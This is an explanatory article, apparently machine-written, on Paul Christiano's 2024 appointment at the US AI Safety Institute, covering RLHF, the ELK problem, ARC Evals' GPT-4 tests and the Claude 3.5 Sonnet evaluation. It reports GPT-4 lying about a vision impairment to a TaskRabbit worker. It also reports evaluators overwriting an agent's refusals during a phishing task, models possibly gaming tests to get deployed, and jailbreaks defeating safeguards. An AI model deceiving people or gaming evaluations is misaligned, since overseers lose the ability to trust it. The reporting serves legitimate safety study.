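# Paul Christiano's 2024 appointment as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute

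## From OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center, 2017 to early 2024

On 16 April 2024, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), a new body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. According to the department's announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, he would design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for capabilities that matter to national security. He came from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he had founded three years earlier to do theoretical research.

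A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A capability evaluation tests what such a model can do, such as whether it can help with a cyberattack, but not what it tends to do when nobody is trying to draw out its abilities. Most of Christiano's research concerned alignment, which means making an AI system try to do what the people responsible for it intend. A system can be aligned but incompetent, or very capable but badly misaligned.

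Christiano studied mathematics at MIT and finished a PhD in learning theory at Berkeley in 2017. He then went to OpenAI, where he eventually led the language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). His best-known work there dates from his first year.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, which someone must first define. This is easy for a video game with a score but much harder for a task like scrambling an egg, an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). A programmer can write a reward that roughly approximates the goal, but the system will often find ways to score well without doing what the programmer wanted.

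Their alternative was to learn the reward from people's choices. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and in the 2017 version it runs as a loop:

1. The system acts in its environment, and software cuts the resulting behaviour into clips one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one. The person can also call them equal, or decline to compare them, in which case the pair is thrown away.
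3. A separate neural network, the reward model, gives every clip a score. Training adjusts those scores until they fit the choices people have made so far.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the system to maximise the reward model's score. The new behaviour supplies new clips, and the loop continues.

The third step needs a rule connecting scores to choices. Write $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the total reward that the model assigns to each clip. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

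$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% with no gap, about 73% with a gap of 1, and about 95% with a gap of 3. Chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' Elo points is used to estimate how often one will beat the other.

To fit the scores, the algorithm penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the model predicted a 73% chance that the person would choose clip 1, the penalty is 0.31 if they did and 1.31 if they chose clip 2. A larger penalty moves the scores further. Because people sometimes press the wrong button, Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten is random, which caps the prediction at 95% however large the gap between the clips' scores.

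The method needed little human time. On simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for the system to perform nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons, the system could not beat the first level of Qbert, but it did better than the baseline on the driving game Enduro because raters rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. The system also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which it isn't clear how anyone would write a reward function by hand. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

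The failure most relevant to what came later occurred when the team collected human comparisons only at the start of training. The reward model captured just part of what people wanted, and the system exploited what it missed. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback has to continue throughout training. That helps as long as the people giving feedback can see what is going wrong.

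The same method works for language models, except that people compare two written answers instead of two clips. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes RLHF as the stage that takes a model trained to predict the next word and tunes it towards answers that human labellers prefer.

### Leaving OpenAI for theory

Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021. On 27 April he introduced the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit for "intent alignment research", in *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021). ARC then had one person, who worked on theory. Christiano saw a good chance that the work would greatly improve alignment within a few years, and a good chance that leading AI companies would then adopt the improvements. He also expected to start testing the ideas in practice soon, and to work on forecasting and strategy.

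He gave his reasons a few days later in a public question session (Christiano, in *AMA*). He mainly wanted to do conceptual and theoretical work, which he had always expected to return to, and didn't think OpenAI was the best place for it. He would probably have gone sooner if a colleague's departure hadn't left him managing the alignment team. Many of the people he talked with at OpenAI were also leaving at about the same time, which made staying less useful. The resulting reshuffle seemed to him a good time to change who ran his team, though he added that this last reason "might have been a rationalization".

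In the same session, he still recommended OpenAI to people who wanted to do applied alignment. He argued that even if alignment turned out not to be very hard, the world might fail at it simply by doing a poor job under pressure. He thought strong teams inside the companies were the best protection against that.

Christiano was more optimistic than his colleagues about how far theory could get. He put the odds at about 50-50 that someone could find an algorithm that looks, on paper, as if it should just work for aligning powerful systems. By his account, his colleagues tended to doubt it would happen but were glad he was trying. He planned to find an algorithm that companies could adopt straight away, publish it, then persuade and advise them until they used it. He also named ways his research might do harm. One was that the techniques he called alignment might speed up the arrival of dangerous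 AI by making systems useful enough to be worth deploying.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

On 14 December 2021 ARC published its first technical report, on a problem it called *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (ELK). RLHF, the 2017 method, was meant for tasks that people cannot demonstrate but can recognise when done well, such as the backflip. ELK concerns cases outside that scope, in which people look at the result and judge it wrongly.

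The report's main example is a vault with a diamond inside. An AI system controls the vault's defences, and a camera points at the diamond. One neural network, the predictor, learns to forecast what the camera will show after any series of actions. Planning software then searches for actions whose forecast video shows the diamond still in place. But a thief could hang a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, and the video would still appear to show the diamond. A predictor good enough to forecast that video may well contain, somewhere in its internal state, the information that the diamond is gone and a photograph is hanging there, but people watching the screen would not know this.

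The natural remedy would be to train another component, a reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" Developers would train the reporter to match people's answers in cases where people are confident.

But two very different reporters would match them. One translates the predictor's internal information into human terms. The other works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Both answer yes if the diamond is safe and no if a thief carries it off in full view. They differ only on the photograph, where the translator answers no and the reporter that imitates human belief answers yes. The photograph would also fool the people labelling the training data, so there is no correct label to tell the two reporters apart. Worse, if a photograph case does slip into the training data, the labellers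 mark it "yes", and training then penalises the translator for answering correctly.

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the same point using a chatbot as the example. If a language model is rewarded for answers that people judge to be true, nothing in the training favours telling the truth over telling people what they already believe. Asking the model whether it is being honest doesn't help, because a truthful model and one that repeats people's beliefs would both answer yes.

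*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as finding the mapping between an AI system's model of the world and a human's. Simple fixes, like hiring more careful labellers or adding cameras, let people check more but still leave things they can't check. ARC deliberately used a harsh standard, in which one person proposes a training strategy and another tries to describe a case, however contrived, where it would produce the wrong reporter. The problem remained open by that standard. When ARC invited outside proposals in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it wrote that it could describe such a failure for every strategy it had thought of.

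This argument concerns what training data can and cannot distinguish, and ARC had no experiment in which a real network learned the wrong reporter. ARC granted that such cases "may or may not come up in practice". Someone who thinks that networks will usually find honest translation simpler to learn can accept the whole argument and still not be very worried. Christiano would presumably reply that nobody knows which is simpler, and that it is bad to have to guess. ARC has since moved on to what it calls formal mechanistic explanations, which are accounts of a network's behaviour derived from its internal computation rather than from running it and observing the results.

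### ARC Evals and the testing of GPT-4

ARC began with theoretical research but soon added a second team, ARC Evals, to measure what existing models could do. Beth Barnes, who had worked on alignment at DeepMind and OpenAI, led the team. It concentrated on one capability, "autonomous replication and adaptation", which meant a model's ability to make money, use it to buy computing power, install copies of itself on new machines, and change its approach when a plan failed.

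Christiano later explained the choice to test for replication. He thought it was probably easier for an AI system than almost anything catastrophic, such as developing new weapons or organising a coup, so a model that failed at it would be unlikely to manage those. He didn't think replication was a good danger to lead with, though, because it sounds like science fiction to most audiences.

OpenAI gave ARC early access to GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, but ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). OpenAI reported that the versions ARC tested were ineffective at replicating autonomously. That finding drew far less attention than an episode in which GPT-4, stuck on a CAPTCHA, got help from a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. The set-up was less autonomous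 than the story suggests. Barnes explained in *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023) that the model had no good way to use the internet, so a person did the browsing on its instructions. Her team thought this did not undermine the conclusion, since proper browsing tools were obviously on their way.

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), which lists Christiano last among its authors, gives the fullest account of the method. The researchers built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, by connecting each model to software that let it run commands and, in most cases, browse the web and hand subtasks to copies of itself. Each agent attempted 12 tasks, for 48 runs in all. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a set of files to stealing a consenting student's university login with a phishing email. The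 evaluators intercepted anything the agents tried to send.

The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing run, one of the GPT-4 agents took more than a hundred actions and produced a fluent, personalised email, but it had researched a different person with the same name. It also refused ten times to continue. Each time, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task", which usually got the agent to continue. Replacing the refusals fit the purpose of the test, which was to find out what the model could do, because a thief who had stolen the model could train them away.

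Another reason Barnes gave for not relying on a model's good behavior was that a capable model might notice people were testing it and say whatever would get it deployed. This is close to the ELK problem in practice. If nobody can yet tell an honest answer from a pleasing one, showing that a model is too weak to do serious harm provides some safety without solving alignment first, but only while models stay that weak.

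Kinniment and colleagues acknowledged that a failed test proves little. It shows that an agent could not do the task with the tools and prompts it had, but better software around the same model, or more training, might change the result. They judged their agents to be far from autonomous replication, but would not say the same of models trained with a hundred times more effective computing power unless somebody ran further tests partway through training.

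According to METR's announcement, ARC Evals left ARC in 2023 to become a separate nonprofit and took the name METR, for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. Christiano stayed at ARC, and METR's *Paul Christiano* lists him as a former technical advisor and board member of METR. He also continued his theoretical work. According to the description of a podcast interview from the period, *Paul Christiano – Preventing an AI Takeover*, he was pressing companies to adopt safety policies while researching a new kind of proof system to explain how models behave.

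### Advice to governments and companies

By the autumn of 2023 the testing work had drawn Christiano into policy. The UK government had set up a taskforce that summer to evaluate frontier models itself, reasoning that companies should not be "marking their own homework". In its first progress report, on 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) listed Christiano among the initial members of its expert advisory board, alongside the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ. ARC Evals was one of the taskforce's first partner organisations.

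Later that month ARC Evals (now METR) published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a proposal for what AI companies should do with test results. In a responsible scaling policy, a developer states what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would stop deploying or building more powerful systems until those protections improve. Capability evaluations make it possible to check whether the developer is keeping that commitment. ARC Evals expected voluntary commitments to fall short even as it proposed them.

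Christiano had helped refine the proposal, and some people concerned about AI risk suspected that it would give companies an excuse to avoid regulation. He replied in October, in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023), that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation, because some companies would never adopt them, nobody would properly oversee those that did, and the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. He wrote that a "sufficiently competent state" would regulate immediately. He supported the policies because he thought they made effective regulation more likely, and said he would have serious reservations if he came to believe they made it less likely.

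Christiano was more favourable to pausing AI development than his critics may have expected. He thought a worldwide, enforced pause that also covered the production of some computing hardware would reduce risk more than any company policy, but he didn't expect the world to agree to one without much clearer evidence of danger. He was less sure about a pause in the West alone, because chips would keep accumulating and allow a faster catch-up later, and development might move to countries with weaker rules.

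He also assessed the policy that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had recently published. He was then a trustee of the trust that elects part of Anthropic's board, which is relevant to his praise. He liked that the policy specified which test results would trigger which precautions, but he called the tests "extremely rough and preliminary". He wanted outside audits of the company's security and independent oversight of policy changes, which Anthropic's own board could approve.

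The most disputed claim in the post was that very good policies, effectively implemented, might cut the risk of catastrophe by a factor of ten. One commenter found this wild, arguing that if alignment is extremely hard, a pause of a few years will not solve it, and even a strong international treaty might only bring the risk down from about 60% to about 50%. Christiano replied that his figure assumed international regulation, not voluntary promises, and that a good policy would force a much longer pause if alignment proved that hard. The disagreement depends on whether clear warning signs would come before a disaster, and whether anyone would act on them. Christiano was fairly confident that the signs would come. He worried mainly that people would not act on them, because he thought almost all of the risk came from failing to manage dangers that were already apparent.

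## The April 2024 appointment and the objections to it

Christiano joined NIST, which is not a regulatory agency, six months after writing that a competent state would regulate AI immediately. NIST develops ways to measure things and publishes technical standards, which companies mostly adopt by choice. Its official mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness. VentureBeat, a technology news site, put NIST's staff at about 3,400 in early 2024 and its annual budget at just over $1.6 billion.

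### The founding of the US AI Safety Institute

NIST released a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. Later that year, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required NIST to start evaluating and auditing what AI systems can do, and to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find out how it fails. US AISI began within NIST in November 2023 to support this work.

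The order came with no money. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told VentureBeat that the institute was an "unfunded mandate", and contrasted its lack of funding with the $100 million available in the UK. In January 2024 senators from both parties asked for $10 million to get the institute started. In March the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, announced that NIST would receive up to $10 million, about 0.6% of the agency's budget. Anthropic had called for $15 million for NIST's AI measurement work in April 2023, before the institute existed.

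Chowdhury still thought NIST was a good place for the work. The agency had long experience with standards, and its staff were career employees, so she expected the work to depend less on who was in power.

### The announcement of 16 April

Raimondo said the country needed "the top talent our nation has to offer" to keep its lead in responsible AI and manage the risks. The work she described was writing guidelines, dealing with civil society and business, and cooperating with allies. The U.S. Department of Commerce named four people alongside Christiano:

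- Adam Russell, chief vision officer, directed the AI division of the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. He is an anthropologist by training and had managed research programs for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.
- Mara Quintero Campbell, acting chief operating officer and chief of staff, came from another part of the Commerce Department, where she had managed operations for 300 staff.
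- Rob Reich, senior advisor, was a political scientist on leave from Stanford. His job was to bring in the views of civil society groups.
- Mark Latonero, head of international engagement, came from the White House science office and had worked on NIST's AI risk framework.

The five new people joined Elizabeth Kelly, the director, and Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, whom the administration had named in February. Kelly was a White House aide who had helped drive the executive order. Christiano was the only one of the five who had made his career in training and testing frontier models.

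Christiano filled a senior technical post at the institute, and Kelly was its director. *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), the transcript of a CSIS event in July 2024, shows the host introducing her as director. On his own website, Christiano describes his former position as technical lead. Some coverage gave the impression that he ran the institute, and in May 2024 TIME described his new role as "leading" it. This mistake made the appointment look like a decision about the institute's whole direction.

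### The seats at Anthropic and METR

Christiano was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. That role was hard to combine with the new job, because Anthropic makes the kind of model he would be testing. According to the company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust has five members with no financial stake in Anthropic. It holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a share of the board that grows to a majority within four years. It also gets notice of actions that could significantly change the company.

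If Christiano had kept his seat on Anthropic's trust while working as a government tester, he would have helped pick the leadership of a company he was testing. He told TIME in an email that he had resigned from the trust before taking the new role. The trust had barely used its power by then. It could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and Anthropic did not announce the trust's first choice until May.

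It is also debatable how much power he gave up. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, pointed out that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Stein-Perlman was still worried about the departure. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had left the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, so the trust had lost both members Stein-Perlman regarded as AI safety experts in under five months. In 2026, a commenter on the post noted that the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine and the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and thought that alignment was less well represented than foreign policy or economics.

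Christiano's roles at METR have also ended. The government job is a likely explanation, but METR gives no date or reason.

### The reported staff revolt

In March 2024, before the appointment was official, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign if it went ahead. They reportedly objected partly to how Christiano was being hired. Raimondo had reportedly chosen him herself, although the post was not a political one, and one source said that the process was rushed and that nobody had known about it until that day. If so, it is understandable that career scientists would object. Chowdhury had praised NIST because politicians did not pick its staff.

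The other complaint was about Christiano's ties to effective altruism. Staff reportedly feared that these would compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out, using evidence and reason, how to benefit others as much as possible. Many of its members give high priority to preventing an AI catastrophe, and some also hold a view called longtermism, which gives great weight to the long-term future of humanity. The movement's reputation had suffered badly from its association with Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

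VentureBeat based its report on "at least two" anonymous sources with direct knowledge of the situation. It did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many people had made the threat, and it quoted no letter or named employee. The sources could have been describing anger across a whole division or only their own. The site had asked Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano for comment and had not heard back when it published. A week later, The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* called the episode a "mutiny". Nobody is publicly known to have resigned over the appointment. The threats may still have been real, since people often threaten to leave and then stay, but the lack of known resignations is a reason not to repeat the story as an established revolt.

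Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, the only expert quoted by name in the report, called Christiano "extremely qualified" to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which the executive order specifically asked NIST to address. He wrote on X that the order's deadlines required a quick hire and that this was something to celebrate. But he also sympathised with the scientists. He said NIST was used to careful, well-grounded measurement and now had to build a program for testing "hypothetical risks from general purpose models". He hoped Raimondo would weigh the loss and reconsider if the appointment drove out star scientists.

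"Extremely qualified" describes Christiano's experience with testing AI models better than his knowledge of weapons. His background was in machine learning, and his organisation had tested models' ability to replicate themselves and carry out tasks such as phishing. He knew how to run capability evaluations, which is a large part of testing for weapons knowledge, but he was not a weapons expert, and the institute would still need people who could judge the quality of a model's answers about pathogens.

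Leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties had already made a more substantive complaint about objectivity in December 2023, when they wrote to NIST about a planned research partnership with RAND, which has links to effective altruism. They criticised the agency for lacking transparency and for not announcing a competition for its research grants. They also wrote that findings in AI safety research were "often self-referential" and had received too little criticism from outside experts.

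This is a fair worry about any small field whose members fund, employ and cite one another. The best reply in Christiano's case is probably his organisation's record. ARC Evals could have raised the alarm about GPT-4, but it reported that the model was ineffective at replicating itself. That is only one result, and the general remedy is to publish enough about each test for outsiders to check it.

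### The "doomer" label and the 50% figure

After the official announcement, much of the attention went to Christiano's past prediction about the risk from AI. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) put "AI 'doomer'" in its headline and said he had once predicted a 50% chance that AI development would end in doom for humanity. In March, The Daily Beast had described the prediction in stronger terms, as a "50/50" chance of AI wiping out humanity.

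The number came from an April 2023 interview with the podcast Bankless. Christiano said that "maybe you're getting more up to a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI systems reach human level (Bove, 2023, *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*). In the same interview he put the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die at 10 to 20%, which SiliconANGLE also quoted further down in its article.

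Christiano saw people misreading these numbers and published a breakdown within days. He distinguished between people dying and humanity having a bad future, and between harm done by AI and harm from other causes while AI is rapidly changing the world. He defined an AI takeover as AI systems that don't share human values ending up governing the world, whether or not anyone dies. By "powerful AI" he meant AI good enough to make human labour obsolete.

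| Outcome | Christiano's estimate, April 2023 | How it adds up |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build, plus 7% by smarter systems that AI builds later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, plus 9% from other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, plus 9% mass death from other causes, plus 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

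The rows overlap, so you can't add them. The 11% in the second row is part of the 22% in the first, and both the 22% and the 9% reappear in the third.

The podcast's "50-50" corresponds to the 46% in the last row. That figure includes the 20% chance that most humans die. The other 26%, more than half of what Christiano was calling doom, covers outcomes in which most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives, possibly under AI rule or in a terrible political order that nobody can undo. By "most humans die" he meant that more than half do, which is a lower bar than extinction. The Daily Beast's 50% chance of AI wiping out humanity is therefore two and a half times his figure for a less extreme outcome. Nearly half of his 20% also comes from wars and other causes that he would not have described as death "from AI".

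The headlines also omitted a condition of Christiano's estimate. He was talking about the period after human-level AI exists, while "AI development would end in doom" sounds like a forecast about all AI development, including the systems of 2023.

On the podcast, Christiano described a catastrophe in a world that had already deployed AI everywhere, so that people would be helpless if the systems turned against them. Yann LeCun, then directing AI research at Meta, had dismissed as "utterly impossible" the idea of AI developing uncontrollable abilities overnight. Christiano could agree with LeCun and keep his estimates, because he didn't expect the catastrophe to come suddenly.

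Christiano called the figures best guesses and said he might give 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next. Only the 15% had much to do with his work, and he advised people not to defer even to that. Some people also misread him in the other direction, as more optimistic than he was. One reader who put the chance of an irreversibly damaged future at 80 to 90% had assumed Christiano's number was closer to 20% than to 50%.

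Whether this makes him a "doomer" depends on what the word means. A 20% chance that most humans die is an extraordinary thing to believe, and anyone who finds it absurd will find it almost as absurd as 50%. But the word also suggests someone who is sure that disaster is coming, and Christiano was not. He wrote that he had little sympathy for people who were confident either that the risk was real and hard to fix or that it wasn't. He also thought effort made a large difference. He put the chance that human-built systems would take over at 15% given the efforts he expected, and at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it, though he doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent scenario.

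The critics' main concern was about priorities, so getting the number right does not answer it. As VentureBeat summarised it, they thought that attention to a hypothetical catastrophe was coming at the expense of harms people could already measure, such as bias, misinformation and ordinary security failures. The trade-off was real, because the institute had at most $10 million to spend and could not work on everything. But the executive order had set the focus on weapons before Christiano's appointment, so a critic who disliked that focus disagreed with the White House more than with him. Testing whether an existing model can help someone make a weapon also does not depend on any estimate of the chance of AI takeover, and someone who puts that chance at zero can still use the result.

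### Whether a standards agency suited the work

A different objection came from people who admired Christiano and shared his concerns. In online discussion of the appointment, one of them argued that NIST was the wrong place for him because the agency is conservative and its standards mostly cover objective matters on which the science is settled. AI safety research, the commenter argued, had no agreed methods and hardly any agreed concepts.

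Another participant replied that Christiano had been hired to test what models can do, not to do alignment research, and that calling this testing alignment confused two different activities. The reply describes the job correctly. But the critic answered that the kind of testing METR does is also open-ended and unsettled, so the argument holds whatever the work is called. That seems right too, since Kinniment and colleagues had conceded that a failed test proves little, a problem that doesn't arise in measuring a kilogram.

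A more promising answer was for METR and the companies' own teams to invent the tests, and for a government body to turn the ones that worked into explicit standards. NIST is well suited to writing those standards, provided that the tests are stable enough to standardise.

One sceptic doubted that it would, arguing that units of measurement help engineers because they reflect laws of nature, and that AI has no such laws yet. Standards written too early, in this view, tend to be vague descriptions that look scientific. The sceptic's example was biosafety levels, the four grades of precaution for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, which AI companies had begun to imitate in their safety policies. Accidents had been frequent even in laboratories that were trying to follow the rules. A participant who had worked on biosecurity disagreed, defending the precautions themselves and blaming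 patchy oversight and a system that ranks germs from a list instead of assessing the actual risk. The two never settled the question, but either explanation would be a warning for AI testing, where a model could pass every test on a list and still be dangerous in some way the list leaves out.

People also raised NIST's record in cryptography. NIST had once published a standard for generating random numbers that contained a weakness many experts believe the National Security Agency planted, and some people had not trusted NIST since. They could imagine a government quietly designing AI tests to overlook something its own agencies were doing. The developer of a free cryptography library described a different problem, one that involved no bad faith. A NIST rule allowed certification only if he distributed the library as a finished program. Users then had to trust that he hadn't hidden anything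 in it, which made it less secure than code they could inspect. NIST would not grant an exception. He had told Christiano about this as an example of what to avoid.

It was harder to identify a better agency for the work. People suggested the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Energy, a body shared by several agencies, or a new agency. The two departments have more experience with national security, which Commerce rarely handles, and a new agency would take time to set up. By April 2024 the choice also made little practical difference, because the executive order had given the work to NIST.

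Some of Christiano's supporters were more concerned about what would happen after a test. They hoped he would get officials to decide in advance what to do if a model had dangerous capabilities. They also worried that politicians might treat a testing program as enough. NIST could measure a model and publish guidance about it, but had no power to stop a company from releasing the model.

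## What the job involved and what the institute did, 2024 to 2026

Besides running tests, Christiano would contribute guidance on how to run them and on how to put risk mitigations into practice, according to his staff page, NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024). He had no legal power over the companies, and no law required a developer to let US AISI test a model. President Biden's executive order told developers of the largest models to report the results of their own safety tests, but it did not require them to let government staff run tests.

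In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), Garance Burke of the Associated Press contrasted this with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and prescribes national standards.

### Access by agreement

The institute relied on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. On 29 August 2024 it announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had each signed a memorandum of understanding setting out how it would receive access to major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, so a company could stop cooperating without breaking the law.

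Companies do benefit from this arrangement. Anthropic later wrote that government testers had examined several versions of its jailbreak defences before it deployed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and that their findings helped strengthen those defences. But a tester who depends on a company's goodwill has a reason not to upset it.

The institute's main written guidance was NIST AI 800-1, on managing the misuse of dual-use foundation models. These are general-purpose models with ordinary uses that could also help someone do serious harm, such as building a weapon. NIST published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. Under the draft guidance, which was also voluntary, developers would predict how people might misuse a planned model, protect it from theft, test it before release and watch for misuse afterwards. The guidance closely fits the advisory part of Christiano's job description,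 but NIST published it as the institute's work, not his.

### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic gave US AISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, a limited period to test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it on 22 October 2024. The institutes shared their first findings with Anthropic before the release. On 19 November they published a summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and a much longer technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024). They ran separate tests of the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and of the strength of its safeguards. They compared the model with the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview.

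For many of the tests, the institutes turned the model into an agent, much as ARC Evals had done with GPT-4. The model proposed one command at a time and received the output before proposing the next. Staff first practised on a separate set of tasks and fixed any prompts or tools that were limiting the model's performance.

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
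| 40 public hacking challenges (Cybench) | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| 29 hacking challenges for a technical non-expert | UK | 90% | 82% |
| 14 hacking challenges for an apprentice in cybersecurity | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving machine learning models, where 100% is the best human result | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% |

In the three hacking rows, the model got ten attempts at each challenge, and one success was enough. The institutes reasoned that someone who can easily check whether an attack has worked can keep trying until it does. Allowing ten attempts raises the scores a lot. If a model succeeds one time in ten and its attempts are independent, its chance of solving the challenge at least once in ten tries is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. On Cybench, the upgraded Sonnet's success rate for single attempts was 26.5%.

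Several of the gaps in the table are too small to mean much. On Cybench the upgraded Sonnet solved 13 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. The gap in the apprentice row is also one challenge, five against four. US AISI found no statistically significant improvement over the older Sonnet on the machine learning tasks either.

The Cybench results are more informative about difficulty. Each challenge came from a competition, so US AISI knew how long the fastest human team had taken to solve it. No model solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest team more than 75 minutes.

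In biology, US AISI tested the upgraded Sonnet with multiple-choice questions about practical research. The model was clearly worse than human experts at questions about laboratory protocols, scientific figures and DNA cloning, and about as good as they were at reading tables. It did slightly better than the experts on DNA and protein sequences, but only when it could use a programming tool with biology software.

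These questions did not test knowledge of biological weapons, and US AISI listed that as a gap for future work. UK AISI chose not to publish its biology findings. Readers can therefore learn little from the public results about the danger that most worried governments, and it is hard to see how the institutes could publish much more without helping people who might want to build such weapons.

The model's safeguards did badly. US AISI tried variants of publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and the model complied with most harmful requests in every category. UK AISI reused an attack it had built for the older Sonnet, unchanged, and the upgraded model complied with 78% of the requests from one public dataset on a single try and 98% within five tries. Both institutes noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other companies'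 models.

US AISI and UK AISI acknowledged several limits to their testing. They had little time, so ordinary users would probably find better ways to use the model and to break its safeguards. They spent far less on each task than a human's labour would have cost, which may have understated what the model could do. They had also tuned their agents mainly for the two Sonnet models, which could put the OpenAI models at a disadvantage. Most importantly, they wrote that nobody should take the results as a sign that the model was safe or appropriate for release, a decision that stayed with Anthropic.

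### A new administration and a new name

Donald Trump rescinded Biden's executive order soon after he returned to office in January 2025. The institute survived but lost its leaders. NIST's director had stepped down at the start of the year, and Kelly announced her departure in early February. She wrote on LinkedIn that no other group in the US government could match the institute's technical skill or subject expertise. Her claim had some basis, since few other parts of the government were testing unreleased frontier models.

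Two weeks later, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 NIST employees, about one in seven. The cuts were aimed at people still on probation, which usually lasts a year, and Christiano had been at the institute for only ten months. Meyer (2025) wrote in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that the cuts might be fatal for the institute, because it was so new that most of its staff were on probation.

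The new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had sounded friendlier at his confirmation hearing, where he praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI and said he wanted to set light-touch standards that the rest of the world would follow. He kept the institute but changed its name. On 3 June 2025, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he announced that it would become the "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

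CAISI kept the voluntary agreements and the tests for national security risks. Its main new tasks were to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The center was renamed in autumn 2026, but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists these tasks. It also limits the security tests to "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

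Dropping "safety" from the institute's name probably mattered less for Christiano's job than it seemed to. The 2024 job description was already about national security, and the institute kept cyberattacks and weapons on its list of risks. An AI takeover is much harder to count as a "demonstrable risk" unless something close to one has already happened.

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the new focus and said lawmakers now had to give CAISI enough resources and authority to do the work. The renaming did not give CAISI the power to demand a model from anyone.

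### The evaluation of DeepSeek

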